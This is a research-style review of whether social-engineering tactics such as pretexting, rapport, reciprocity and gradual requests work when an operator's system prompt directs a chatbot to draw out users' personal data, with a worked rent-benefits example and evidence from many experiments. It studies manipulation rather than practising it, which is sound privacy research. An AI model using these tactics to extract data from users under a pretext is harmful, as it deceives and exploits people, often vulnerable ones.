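# Pretexting and Rapport-Building in System Prompts That Make Chatbots Collect Users' Personal Data

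## What pretexting is and how a system prompt can do the same work

Social engineering uses psychological influence or deception to get people to reveal information or take some action. Examples include phishing emails, fake support calls, and visitors who talk their way past a reception desk. In pretexting, one of its older forms, the social engineer invents a situation or reason, the pretext, that makes a request for information seem normal, and then makes the request. People in Britain also call this blagging. US law forbids using it to obtain bank or telephone records.

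A chatbot built on a language model can now do the asking in place of a person. Anyone who deploys one can write a system prompt that gives it an invented reason for wanting a user's details, a friendly manner and an order in which to ask. It is less clear whether the old techniques still work when a chatbot uses them. A language model has no evident purpose of its own in asking, and it shows none of the signs, such as a nervous voice, that people look for in a liar. That might put users at ease, but the friendliness might equally have no effect because there is no person for them to like.

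A 1978 bank theft illustrates how a person uses pretexting. Stanley Mark Rifkin worked for a contractor that was developing a backup system for the wire-transfer room at Security Pacific National Bank in Los Angeles. According to Mitnick and Simon's *The Art of Deception* (2002), which draws on published reports that vary, he entered the room on the pretence of taking notes and read the day's security code off a slip of paper the clerks had posted. He then called the room from a pay phone in the lobby, posing as "Mike Hansen" of the bank's International Department. He gave an office number and the code, and ordered a transfer of $10.2 million. The clerk asked for an interoffice settlement number, which he had not prepared for. He said he would check, then called another department posing as a wire-room employee and got the number. When he called back with it, the clerk thanked him.

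The call for the settlement number is a simple example of pretexting. The caller pretended to be someone else and asked a routine question, so the person who was asked had no reason to be suspicious.

Social engineers seldom rely on the pretext alone. They also build rapport, a sense of ease, warmth and mutual attention between two parties in a conversation. They use reciprocity, the tendency to return what one receives, which includes answering another person's disclosure (any personal information given during a conversation) with one's own. They often make escalating requests, asking for something small first and for more later. Psychologists call the basic form of this foot-in-the-door. Sometimes they use targeted elicitation, which seeks one chosen kind of information, such as a phone number, rather than whatever the target happens to reveal.

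### Who sees what in a deployed chatbot

A deployed chatbot usually involves three parties. The provider, such as OpenAI or Google, trains and runs the language model. The operator is the person or company that uses the model to deploy a chatbot and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives along with the conversation. The user types messages and reads the replies.

Operators write system prompts in ordinary language, and much of what they include is harmless, such as a name, a tone, opening hours and topics to avoid. The same prompt can also include instructions about which personal details to ask for and what explanation to give. Users normally don't see the prompt, only the operator's branding, a text box, the replies and perhaps a link to a privacy notice. A user can ask the chatbot why it asked for her age, but she can't check its answer against the instructions.

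Whether the operator receives what she types depends on how it set up the service. If the chatbot runs on the operator's own website or app, her messages normally pass through the operator's software, and the operator can keep the whole transcript. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a third party configures with its own instructions and can publish in OpenAI's store. The conversation takes place on OpenAI's platform, and the third party does not get a copy by default. If the third party has connected the custom GPT to an outside service of its own, the chatbot can send details there. A chatbot may therefore draw out a good deal that its operator never sees. This does not happen in an experiment, because the researchers run the chatbot and keep the transcripts.

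The threat here is an operator who misuses a service that otherwise works as designed. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks from language models, also covers two threats that work differently. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the chatbot leak data or act against its user. In training-data extraction, someone queries a model to recover text from its training data.

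### What practitioners say makes a pretext work

The best-known description of the method comes from Kevin Mitnick, who began talking his way into telephone and computer networks in his teens and turned to security work after his arrest. *Security at a Glance*, the reference section of the book he wrote with Simon, divides an attack into a cycle of four steps. First, the attacker researches the target in annual reports, press clippings or the rubbish. Second, he builds rapport and trust, and may use inside information, pose as someone else, name people the target knows, claim authority or ask for help. Third, he exploits that trust by asking for information or an action, or he gets the target to ask him for help, which Mitnick and Simon call a reverse sting. Finally, he uses what he has learned, and repeats the cycle if it is only a step towards a larger goal.

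In their chapter on trust, Mitnick and Simon hold that the more a contact resembles business as usual, the less suspicion it raises, and that people trust easily when they have no reason to be suspicious.

Christopher Hadnagy, a security consultant, defines pretexting as "the art of creating a context or occasion for a conversation" that makes success more likely, according to a 2021 post by his organisation, Social-Engineer. On this account, a pretext consists of a role and a justification for the encounter. Hadnagy also uses the word for presenting selected parts of the truth in everyday life. In the post's example, a patient querying a bill feels angry, tired and confused, but lets the billing office see only the tiredness and confusion. This broader sense matters for chatbots because it includes pretexts that contain no false statements.

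Much of the rest is practical advice. Social-Engineer's *Successful Pretexting* recommends research, a simple story, a role close to the social engineer's own experience and a situation that already concerns the target. It also advises a caller whose story fails to make a polite excuse rather than hang up, because an abrupt end alerts the target. Two of the ten steps in Social-Engineer's *Instant Rapport* concern body language and the voice. Most of the others could be used in an email, including validating what people say, asking open questions and giving a little information to get some back.

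Social-Engineer's *The Attack Cycle* gives more attention to the ending than Mitnick does. In its account, a good attack stops before the target wonders what is going on and leaves the target feeling that they have done someone a good turn. Mouton, Malan and colleagues, in *Social Engineering Attack Framework* (2014), made this a separate step, the debrief, in which the attacker returns the target to a normal mood so that the target will not dwell on the conversation. They also put the choice of a goal and a target before the research, and they split exploitation into two steps, first bringing the target into a useful emotional state and then eliciting the information. They leave out Mitnick's last step. They argue that talking someone out of a password is social engineering but logging in with it is not, since the login has no human element.

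To explain why people comply, writers on the subject often turn to the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* first appeared in 1985. Mouton and colleagues list six "compliance principles" that correspond to his. People comply more readily with someone they like, someone who has treated them favourably before (reciprocity) or someone in authority, and with a request that fits a position they have already taken (commitment or consistency). They also comply more readily when something is scarce or when compliance seems socially correct. Consistency would explain why agreeing to a small request should make people readier to agree to a larger one, and reciprocity would explain why hearing a confidence should make them readier to share one.

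Stajano and Wilson (2011), in *Understanding scam Victims*, came to a similar list by way of fraud. Frank Stajano lectures on computer security at Cambridge. Paul Wilson is a conjuror who helped to make *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series that replayed hundreds of common scams on unsuspecting people in front of hidden cameras, then debriefed them and gave them their money back. From these scams the two extracted seven principles:

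- Distraction: people absorbed in what interests them fail to notice what else is happening.
- Social compliance: people have learned not to question authority.
- Herd: suspicious people relax when everyone around them seems to run the same risk.
- Dishonesty: people who have done something shady themselves are easier to hook and slower to complain.
- Kindness: people like to help.
- Need and greed: anyone who knows what people want can steer them.
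- Time: people under pressure to decide quickly reason less.

Stajano and Wilson compare their list with Cialdini's and find that all of his principles apply to the scams they studied. They conclude that the exact list matters less than the existence of a small set of patterns that hustlers have always exploited.

### How much of this rests on anecdote

Mitnick and Simon state in the introduction to their book that their anecdotes are "purely fictional" unless they say otherwise. The Register's *Kevin Mitnick's 'lost' bio* (2003) calls them "factional". As evidence of his own skill, Mitnick recalls that he used to practise by ringing people for information he did not care about, and could soon get nearly anything he went after. Mouton and colleagues complain that the book explains its well-known four-step cycle only briefly and leaves it open to interpretation.

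Hadnagy's first manual, *Social Engineering: The Art of Human Hacking*, is no better supported where its claims can be checked. Its section on *Building Instant Rapport* opens with a former co-worker's saying that rapport matters more than breathing, and with a definition from Wikipedia. The case studies near the end come from Mitnick, Hadnagy himself and sources labelled "top-secret". When practitioners give success rates, these are also poorly supported. In a white paper for the Black Hat security conference, MacDougall cites "past history" for his claim that intelligence agents succeed over 80% of the time in making contact with targets by telephone, but nobody could reproduce that figure or say what it counts. He adds from his own experience that an attack usually succeeds once contact is made.

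Mouton (2016) found that published records of real attacks were few and incomplete, with steps and whole phases missing, and had to generalise from them to build templates.

Stajano and Wilson have stronger evidence. Their scams happened to people who did not know they were on television, and a refereed journal version replaced their original 2009 technical report. Even so, they say that the material began as a TV show and not as a controlled experiment. Producers of a programme about how scams work have little reason to show the people who walked away, and a success rate can't be calculated without counting them. Stajano and Wilson describe Cialdini's book as drawing on undercover field research among salespeople, and experimental psychologists have tested some of his principles one at a time.

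So the manuals are good evidence that people have fallen for these techniques, but poor evidence of how often, and even worse evidence of which part of a technique made it succeed. A caller who is warm, well informed and plausible may succeed only because they are plausible. This makes the manuals harder to apply to chatbots, which have some of these qualities and lack others.

### The human method and the chatbot, part by part

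In an invented case, a woman has applied for help with her rent. In one version, a man phones her and poses as a clerk at the benefits office to get her personal details. In the other, she looks for advice online and finds a chatbot that helps people work out what they can claim. Its operator also wants her personal details and has written the system prompt to get them.

| Part of the method | The caller | The benefits-advice chatbot |
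|---|---|---|
| Invented role | Poses as a clerk who handles her file | Appears as an adviser under the website's name |
| Reason for asking | Claims that an error in the file may hold up her payment | Presents every detail as necessary for working out her claim |
| Warmth | Apologises for the trouble and sympathises about the forms | Acknowledges the strain she describes and thanks her for her answers |
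| Order of requests | Confirms her name and street, then asks for her date of birth and bank details | Starts with her town and household, then moves on to income, health and a phone number |
| Prior research | Knows from a discarded letter that she applied last month | Knows nothing until she describes her situation |
| Exit | Tells her that the file is now in order and says goodbye | Gives her a usable estimate of what she can claim |

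The caller has to know the office's jargon, keep his story straight, improvise when a question catches him out, and stay calm. Rifkin broke out in a sweat when the clerk asked for the settlement number. *Enacting social engineering* (Pimentel and Steinmetz, 2022) drew on interviews with social engineers to study the emotional side of such work. A language model has learned the jargon in training and has no nerves to control. Unlike the caller, who claims to be someone he is not, the chatbot appears as what it is, software that gives advice about benefits. The woman knows this, but she may be wrong about whose interests it serves. The common roles Mitnick and Simon list, from the new employee who needs help to the police officer, are all human, so their experience doesn't show whether people extend the same trust to a machine.

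The chatbot's clearest advantage over the caller is the reason it can give for asking. The caller has interrupted the woman's day and has to explain why, and if the explanation is unconvincing she may ring the office to check. The chatbot needs much less explanation, because she went to it for help and advice on benefits really does depend on income, household and health. The service itself is the pretext, so the operator need only add to a list of questions that is already partly legitimate. The woman would need to know the benefit rules to tell which questions the advice doesn't require.

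A scam in Stajano and Wilson's collection works this way. The hustlers set up a fake recruitment agency and, at registration, collected each applicant's mother's maiden name, date of birth, bank details and passport number. They also got PINs by asking applicants to protect their data with a four-digit code, since many people use one code for everything. Stajano and Wilson attribute the scam's success to distraction. They say the applicant is so engrossed in finding a job that she never suspects the agency might be a fraud. Their need-and-greed principle also applies, because it holds that a person in dire straits finds it very hard to question an offer of help, and some people who ask a chatbot about rent support will be in that position.

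Du and colleagues describe the same thing with a travel chatbot that asks for financial details or contact numbers while planning an itinerary, saying they will improve the service. They expect users to comply because people tend to see language models as helpful assistants and so assume the details are necessary. This expectation rests on argument, and it takes an experiment to show how users actually respond.

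To seem warm, a human asker needs either real interest in the other person or a good imitation of it, kept up for the whole conversation. Much of the imitation depends on the body and the voice, which a text chatbot lacks. The verbal part is easy for a language model, which can write an attentive, validating reply to the fortieth message as readily as to the first. Reciprocity is harder. A caller who mentions his own trouble with a landlord offers something, even if he made it up. Any story a chatbot tells about its own life is invented, and the user has every reason to know it. Whether reciprocity still works then depends on why people reciprocate, which the practitioners never had cause to work out. It should fail if it depends on a sense of owing something to someone, but if it is closer to a conversational habit, in which one confidence prompts another, it may survive even though the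 user knows that nobody confided anything.

Ordering the requests requires a plan, a memory of what the target has already said and a sense of when to ask for more. This is not very difficult for a chatbot, because the operator can put the plan in the system prompt and the model can draw on the conversation so far. The psychological effect on users is less certain. According to the consistency principle, people who have taken a position go along with later requests that fit it. They may do so partly to avoid looking inconsistent to the other person, and a user may not care how she looks to software. She may also be used to online forms that begin with a postcode and end with a bank account, so a gradual order may seem normal to her and have no added effect.

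The two methods differ most in how much research on the target comes first. According to Social-Engineer's *The Attack Cycle*, attackers spend most of their time on this research because the success of most attacks depends on it. Mouton and colleagues tie the quality of the relationship to the quality of the information gathered beforehand. The benefits chatbot starts with no information about the woman, so it cannot establish its credibility by mentioning last month's application. It hardly needs to, since she describes her situation to get advice, and each answer supplies material for the next question. The operator cannot choose who uses the chatbot, so the method suits collecting many people's details but is of little use for getting a particular person's.

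Operators can change some of this through engineering. Commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini now have long-term memory features that keep details such as a user's location or occupation between sessions, according to Du and colleagues. They also review work on automated profiling, in which a language model infers personal attributes from people's public posts. In an early study, GPT-4 did this about as well as human analysts who had extra context. An operator who knew a user's identity could in principle combine such a profile with a chatbot. Du and colleagues, however, place the chatbot itself in the investigation stage of an attack. In their view, it gathers material for a later fraud, as a human social engineer would have done before calling the target.

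Ending the conversation is the stage that takes a chatbot the least skill. A human caller has to stop in time and leave the target content, and Mouton and colleagues consider the debrief important enough to model separately. With a chatbot, the user decides when to stop, usually because she has what she came for. A correct estimate of her rent support is a better ending than any a caller could improvise. The chatbot's disadvantage is that a chat often leaves a transcript in which she, or someone she shows it to, can reread every question, while a phone call normally leaves her with only her memory of it.

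### What evidence can test

If the practitioners are right about people, and if their techniques carry over to language models, several things should show up in data.

If pretexting and rapport-building work, users should disclose more to a chatbot that uses them than to one that openly asks for the same information. Comparing such a chatbot with an ordinary assistant that never asks for personal details would show only that asking works. A randomised trial with 502 people has compared system prompts that use these techniques with prompts that ask openly. If the service a chatbot offers is itself the pretext, however, asking openly already benefits from it, and rapport may add little.

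The disclosures should also be true, but this prediction is harder to test than the one about quantity. Lying is easier in a text box than face to face. A wary user who does not want to argue can type a false birthday or phone number in a few seconds and carry on, and a researcher who only counts disclosures will record that as a success for the chatbot. To test for truth, researchers have to check the answers against facts known from elsewhere or, failing that, ask participants afterwards whether they lied.

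If a system prompt does the same work as pretexting, users should disclose more while their suspicion stays low. Mitnick and Simon's business as usual and Social-Engineer's contented target both imply that people give more without feeling pressed. A chatbot that collects more but strikes its users as intrusive is closer to pestering than to social engineering. Chatbots also give users fewer cues, the observable signs, such as hesitation or an odd request, from which people infer that someone is deceiving them, and this could help the operator. A chatbot does not hesitate, so users are left mostly with odd requests, which are harder to spot when a service has good reason to ask personal questions.

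Finally, gradual requests should get more personal data than the same requests made at once. A fair test would keep the items and wording the same and vary only the order and pace. There are also reasons to expect the opposite result. Each exchange gives the user another chance to lose patience or wonder why the chatbot needs to know, and someone who wants an answer about her rent may prefer to provide everything in one message.

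## Experiments in which people ask other people for information

Experimenters decide in advance whom to approach, so they can count the refusals that practitioners leave out. Since the 1960s they have tested most of the techniques in the manuals, often on people who did not know they were in an experiment.

### Pretexts by telephone, in person and by email

The most direct tests of pretexting come from the University of Twente in the Netherlands. *Experimental social engineering* (Bullée, 2017) reports three experiments on employees. Strangers visited 162 of them at work and asked for their office keys. Callers tried to get 92 to download and run software from an untrustworthy website. A phishing email asked 593 for personally identifiable information. Among people with no training, 59% handed over the key and 40% installed the software. Fewer people complied with the email, 19% when it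 was generic and 29% when it opened with a personalised sentence.

Of these experiments, the email experiment is the most similar to a chatbot conversation, since it requested personal information using only text. Adding one personalised sentence, based on advance research about the recipient, raised compliance by about ten percentage points. A chatbot usually lacks such research about its user.

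*Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's summary for CREST, a British centre for security research, reports his survey of academic researchers in the Netherlands. None said they would install software for a cold caller, and 3% said they would give a stranger their key. Because so few people expect to comply, asking them how they would respond to a manipulative chatbot is unlikely to produce a useful estimate.

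In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues describe an experiment in which four undergraduates phoned 48 academics, told them their computers were sending out spam, and offered to help fix the problem. The targets had to enter their employee number before they could download the supposed remedy. Of the 26 who had received no training, 12 complied. The target's age, the target's sex and the identity of the caller made no measurable difference, so the result probably did not depend on one persuasive caller.

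However, every target heard the same story, and no caller asked anyone to run the software without giving a reason. This limits what we can learn about pretexting from the calls. Some of the academics might have run the software simply because a polite person asked, and there is no way to tell how many.

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz tested the effect of giving a reason in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978). They had someone ask people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if given the empty reason that the person had to make copies. With twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. The groups were small and the favour was only a place in a queue, but the results suggest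 that almost any reason will do for a trivial request, while a larger one needs a reason that makes sense. Asking for a bank account number is a larger request, so an operator whose service has a plausible use for the number should have an advantage.

The asker's apparent identity also affects what people disclose. In ten telephone phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university, a faked caller ID made them significantly more likely to reveal their Social Security number. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson called 186 people at a university, using 27 scripts that differed in pretext and elicitation method. The callers deceived a large fraction of them, even though the researchers had warned everyone to expect a scam call within three months. The researchers think telephone scams can work better than emails partly because people in a live conversation feel pressed to answer quickly. Chatbot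 users, by contrast, can take as long as they like to reply.

Bullée (2018), in *On the anatomy of social engineering attacks*, examined 74 scenarios from four books by social engineers and found that the attackers used authority considerably more often than any other of Cialdini's principles. Yet in Bullée's own experiments, invoking authority had no effect on compliance. The methods social engineers favour in their books may therefore not be the ones that work.

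In *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017) directly asked people in the shopping district of a medium-sized Dutch town for personal data. Of those asked, 79% gave an email address and 44% gave nine of the 18 digits of their bank account number. About 90% of those who shopped online said what they had bought and where. These rates are high for questions from strangers in the street, and a more elaborate approach would have little room to raise them, except for the bank digits.

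### What training and warnings changed

Bullée also tested a defence by telling some employees, before the visits and calls, how scammers operate and how to respond. Of the informed employees, 37% gave up their keys, compared with 59% of the others, and 17% installed the software, compared with 40% of the others.

The protection seems to have been short-lived. In the study of 48 academics, departmental secretaries emailed a leaflet about scams and handed out card holders printed with a reminder, either one or two weeks before the calls. One person in 11 complied after one week and six in 11 after two weeks, no better than the untrained group. Bullée and colleagues conclude that such campaigns work only in the short term.

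Groups of 11 are small for such a conclusion. Bullée and colleagues' chi-squared tests gave significant differences between the one-week group and each of the others, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups better, puts both p-values at about 0.06, just above the usual threshold. The researchers also counted anyone who could not recall the leaflet as untrained, so the trained groups contained only people who had given it some attention. This makes the two-week result harder to explain, because the people who complied after two weeks said they remembered the material. The researchers also cite a phishing experiment in which people's skill at sorting emails did not decline significantly in the week after training. It is plausible that the effect of training fades, but two weeks is not a reliable estimate of how long that takes.

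Junger and colleagues tested questions meant to remind people of the dangers of social engineering, and an explicit warning against disclosing personal information. Neither reduced disclosure, and there were signs that the warning increased it. The Twente leaflet may have worked better because it described how a scam unfolds, and the caller then acted out something close to it. Shoppers answering questions in the street may have seen no connection between the warning and the person questioning them. If so, a general privacy notice above a chat window would do little good.

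Evidence from the wider field looks better, but much of it does not measure behaviour. *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, describes a meta-analysis of cybersecurity training that found an overall effect of 0.75 standard deviations. In that analysis, 48 studies measured precursors of behaviour such as knowledge, attitudes and intentions, while 33 measured behaviour, sometimes through self-reports. Intentions are a poor substitute for behaviour, since the Dutch academics predicted so badly what they would do on the telephone.

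### Chocolate and passwords

*Trick with treat* (Happ, Melzer and Steffgen, 2016) reports a field experiment on reciprocity with a much larger sample. Seven student interviewers stopped 1,208 people in three towns in Luxembourg and invited them to take a two-minute anonymous survey on information technology. After some questions about password habits, the interviewers asked for the person's current password. If the person declined, they asked for a hint. Everyone received chocolates in Easter wrapping, either at the start, just before the interviewer asked for the password, or at the end. Those who received them at the end served as the control group.

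In the control group, 29.8% of people revealed a password, compared with 39.9% of those who got chocolate at the start and 47.9% of those who got it just before the question. In a model that adjusted for age, sex and password habits, chocolate just before the question roughly doubled the odds of disclosure. The effect of early chocolate was weaker and not statistically significant (p = 0.072), so a gift may have to come right before the request. The share of people who gave either a password or a hint rose only from 83% to 88%, so the chocolate mostly led people who would otherwise have given a hint to reveal a full password.

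The researchers did not verify any of the passwords. After explaining the real purpose, the interviewers asked people whether they had told the truth, and 18.4% admitted lying about the password. The percentages above cover only the 724 people who said they had been truthful, according to the slides on the study, *Social Engineering by Chocolate* (Melzer and Steffgen, 2016). Anyone who lied and then denied it still counts as a success. Excluding everyone else may also have distorted the comparison, because the gift could have affected how willing people were to admit lying. The analysis kept 63% of those who got chocolate at the start, 57% of those who got it just before the question and 60% of the control group. These shares are close enough that the main result probably holds, but the 18-point difference is weaker evidence than it looks because the answers were unverified.

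The same survey also used a small pretext. Near the end, a minute or two after the promise of anonymity, the interviewer said they needed some personal details to prove that the interview had taken place. Even so, 88% of people gave a name and 83% a date of birth. Only half gave a phone number, which a stranger could use to contact them. The survey had no comparison group without the pretext, so its effect is again unknown.

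Happ and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had felt obliged to return a favour, and they acknowledge that they cannot be certain why the chocolate worked. Participants may have felt indebted, or the gift may just have put them in a good mood. A text chatbot cannot give a physical gift, but it can offer a confidence in return for a confidence. The evidence on that kind of exchange comes from research on friendship and acquaintance. Collins and Miller's meta-analysis *Self-Disclosure and Liking* (1994) found that people tend to like those who confide in them, disclose more to those they already like, and like others more after confiding in them. These findings are about people, and they do not show whether strangers will give out a phone number in return for a personal story.

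### Small requests before large ones

*Compliance without Pressure* (1966) provides the oldest and best-known evidence that people are more likely to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. Freedman and Fraser telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they called again and asked whether five or six men could come into the woman's home for two hours to go through her cupboards and list her household products. Of the women who had answered the first questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who heard only the large request. Each group had 36 women.

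In the second experiment, the large request was to put up a big, ugly road-safety sign in the front garden. Only 17% of residents who hadn't been approached before agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign on the same subject. A different person made the second request, two weeks after the first. Because the effect persisted with a new asker, a wish to look consistent to the first one doesn't explain it. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to something small come to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things. That could happen just as well in a conversation with a chatbot.

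No later study has matched the size of the original foot-in-the-door effect. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman, Cole and colleagues, 1983) found that nearly half of the studies it reviewed showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) found only a small effect even under favourable conditions. Correlations in this literature are typically between 0.1 and 0.2. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports direct replications of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

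The timing is also unfavourable for a chatbot. Freedman and Fraser waited days or weeks between requests, whereas a chatbot makes its second request within minutes of the first, and the same asker makes both. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger tested that combination in *When Manipulation Backfires* (1999). People who heard the larger request from the same person straight after the smaller one agreed to it less often than people who heard only the larger one. The first group may have felt that they had already done their share.

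Most of these experiments asked for effort or a favour. In a field experiment with a commercial request for information, Reingen and Kernan (1979) found that starting with a small request did not get significantly more compliance than simply asking. It did do better than door-in-the-face, in which the asker makes a request so large that people refuse it, then makes a smaller one. However, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's post *Do social psychology findings persist over time* reports a successful replication of the classic 1975 door-in-the-face experiment, though that experiment also asked for a favour.

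Acquisti, John and Loewenstein came closest to a fair test of gradual questioning in *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose* (2012). They asked people the same questions about sensitive behaviour in different orders. People admitted to more when the questions went from most to least intrusive than when they went from least to most. A follow-up experiment suggested that people judge later questions against the opening ones, so a moderately intrusive question seems milder after a shocking one than after a bland one.

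This is the opposite of what the manuals recommend. It is not conclusive, because the researchers could not check the admissions, and confessing to bad behaviour in a survey differs from giving a phone number. Survey respondents have also agreed to answer questions, while a user who wants advice on her rent may leave if the chatbot starts by asking for her bank details. Gradual questioning may still help an operator by keeping people in the conversation, even if each later question seems more intrusive than it would have at the start. To separate those effects, an experiment would have to count the people who leave as well as the answers from those who stay.

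Related experiments in the same article are relevant to the herd principle in Stajano and Wilson's list. People who learned that earlier respondents had made sensitive admissions were more willing to make their own. A chatbot could exploit this by mentioning what other users have shared, without claiming any experience of its own.

### Rapport in interviews

Most research on rapport and information comes from police and intelligence interviewing. Gabbert, Hope and colleagues reviewed it in *Exploring the Use of Rapport in Professional Information-Gathering Contexts by Systematically Mapping the Evidence Base* (2021) and found mostly favourable effects. But researchers defined, built and measured rapport in so many ways that it is hard to tell which behaviour produced them. An interviewer in one study might use the witness's name and chat about her coursework, while an interviewer in another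 relies on posture and tone of voice.

A typical experiment, *A Comfortable Witness Is a Good Witness* (Vallano and Schreiber Compo, 2011), showed 111 students a video of a staged crime. An interviewer then built rapport with some of them before asking what they had seen. Those witnesses gave more accurate accounts, mainly because they reported fewer wrong details. Such witnesses have nothing to hide, and rapport helps them remember. A chatbot user already knows her date of birth, so the operator needs to make her more willing to share it, and this kind of experiment doesn't measure willingness.

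Interviews with suspects in custody are a better test of people's willingness to talk. In *Why Tough Tactics Fail and Rapport Gets Results* (2013), Alison, Alison and colleagues coded 418 video recordings of British police interviews with people later convicted of terrorist offences. When interviewers showed respect, empathy and acceptance of the suspect's right to decide whether to talk, suspects engaged more and gave more information. Interviews with even a little hostile or demeaning behaviour produced less. Because the study was observational, some of the influence may have run the other way, since it is easier to be pleasant to a suspect who is inclined to talk.

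Experiments on the Scharff technique can assign the interviewer's approach at random. Hanns Scharff questioned captured Allied airmen for the Luftwaffe and was known for friendly conversations in which he seemed to know most of the answers already and rarely pressed for information. In *The Scharff-Technique* (2014), Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Cancino Montecinos gave participants details of a fictional terrorist plot and told them to reveal neither too much nor too little. An interviewer then used either Scharff's approach or direct questions. Scharff's approach produced more new information. Participants interviewed this way also found it harder to tell what the interviewer wanted to learn, and they underestimated how much they had revealed, whereas those asked direct questions overestimated it. Luke's 2021 meta-analysis of such experiments also found an advantage over direct questioning,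 although most of the data came from one research group in Gothenburg.

Of the studies in which people question other people, those on Scharff's method come closest to what the practitioners promise, which is that people will disclose more and be less aware of doing so. But the participants were protecting a secret they had been given in a script, and they risked nothing of their own by revealing it. Friendliness was also only one part of the method. Scharff's appearance of knowing everything may have mattered more, and that is harder for a chatbot to imitate.

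### The effect a chatbot would have to match

Pretexting has the strongest support, in that plausible stories got between two fifths and three fifths of untrained employees to do something risky. The experiments show much less clearly how much the story added to a bare request. Reciprocity and rapport have moderate support, from one large field experiment with unverified answers and from interview research that mostly concerns other kinds of information. Escalating requests have weak support, and for intrusive survey questions, the best evidence favours asking the most intrusive ones first.

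These results are easier to compare with those of a chatbot trial if all are expressed as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A standard formula converts a pair of percentages into an approximate *d*.

| Experiment | What was added | Complied without it | Complied with it | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happ and colleagues | Chocolate at the start | 29.8% | 39.9% | 0.25 |
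| Happ and colleagues | Chocolate just before the question | 29.8% | 47.9% | 0.43 |
| Bullée, email | A personalised opening sentence | 19.3% | 28.9% | 0.29 |
| Freedman and Fraser, first experiment | A small request three days earlier | 22.2% | 52.8% | 0.75 |

Freedman and Fraser's figure is too high to use as a standard, because later work found correlations of 0.1 to 0.2, which correspond to a *d* of about 0.2 to 0.4. The other rows fall in or near this range. A reasonable benchmark for a chatbot is therefore a *d* of 0.2 to 0.4 compared with one that asks openly for the same data. If 30% of users would give a piece of information to the chatbot that asks openly, an effect of this size would raise that share to between 38% and 47%.

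A trial needs about 100 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a *d* of 0.4, and nearly 400 in each for a *d* of 0.2. The trial with 502 people compared four kinds of system prompt, so each had roughly 125 people if the groups were even. That would probably be enough to detect an effect as large as that of well-timed chocolate, but the trial could easily miss an effect at the lower end of the range.

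## Experiments with computers that asked questions before language models

Decades before language models, researchers had computers ask people personal questions. Participants usually knew they were answering a machine, so these experiments are the oldest direct test of whether reciprocity and warmth require a human interviewer.

### Treating computers as social actors

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University developed the theory that computers are social actors (CASA), which holds that people respond to computers as they do to other people, even though they know the difference. Heyselaar (2023) sets out the theory's reasoning in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. For most of human history only living creatures showed social behaviour, so people evolved quick, automatic reactions to it. Computers appeared too recently for people to have evolved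 different reactions to them.

Nass and his colleagues tested the theory by repeating well-known experiments on how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed the results and concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules" to computers. They describe politeness and reciprocity as habits so well practised that people no longer think about them. In one experiment, people did more work for a computer that had helped them with an earlier task.

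Nass and Moon took the idea of mindlessness from Ellen Langer, whose photocopier experiment found that an empty reason worked only when the favour was small. If people respond to computers mindlessly in the same sense, they may also stop doing so when a request is large enough to make them think.

Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, applied the theory to disclosure in two experiments in which a computer asked people for intimate information. In the first, people's willingness to reveal it depended on whether the computer had first "disclosed" something about itself (reciprocity) and on the sequence of the exchange. The second provided evidence that an intimate exchange could affect how people behaved as consumers in later interactions. The computer could disclose only facts about a machine, so users could hardly have felt that they owed it a confidence in return. This suggests that reciprocity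 is partly a conversational habit.

Reciprocity also seems to occur outside the laboratory. In *An Empirical Study of Self-Disclosure in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ravichander and Black (2018) analysed many social conversations between ordinary users and a voice system. They found signs that users answered the system's disclosures with their own, although the paper calls any disclosure by such a system "patently disingenuous".

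### Disclosing more because nobody is judging

The rival explanation is that people disclose more embarrassing facts to a computer because they don't fear its judgement as they would a person's. Weisband and Kiesler's 1996 meta-analysis found that people revealed more on computerised questionnaires than on conventional ones, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour.

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues cited that finding and tested the explanation with SimSensei, an animated interviewer that spoke, nodded and expressed sympathy. It began with easy questions to build rapport, then asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, and finished with cheerful questions to restore the person's mood. Social engineers recommend a similar order, including the debrief.

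The researchers told some participants that SimSensei was fully automated and told the others that a colleague in another room was watching and controlling it. Independently of this, a hidden operator ran the interviewer in some sessions and software ran it in the rest. The researchers recruited 239 people, then excluded sessions in which the operator learned what the participant had been told and participants who answered incorrectly when asked who had controlled the interviewer. That left 154 participants, and software failures removed another nine.

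Participants who thought they were talking to a computer scored 16.5 on a scale of fear of negative evaluation, compared with 18.6 for those who thought a person was in control. They also reported trying less hard to make a good impression. Whether a computer or a person was really in control made no difference to either score. The paper gives an effect size of *d* = 0.75 for fear, but the value calculated from its means and standard errors is about 0.4. That is at the top of the range a chatbot would have to match, though the scale measures how people felt about disclosing rather than what they disclosed.

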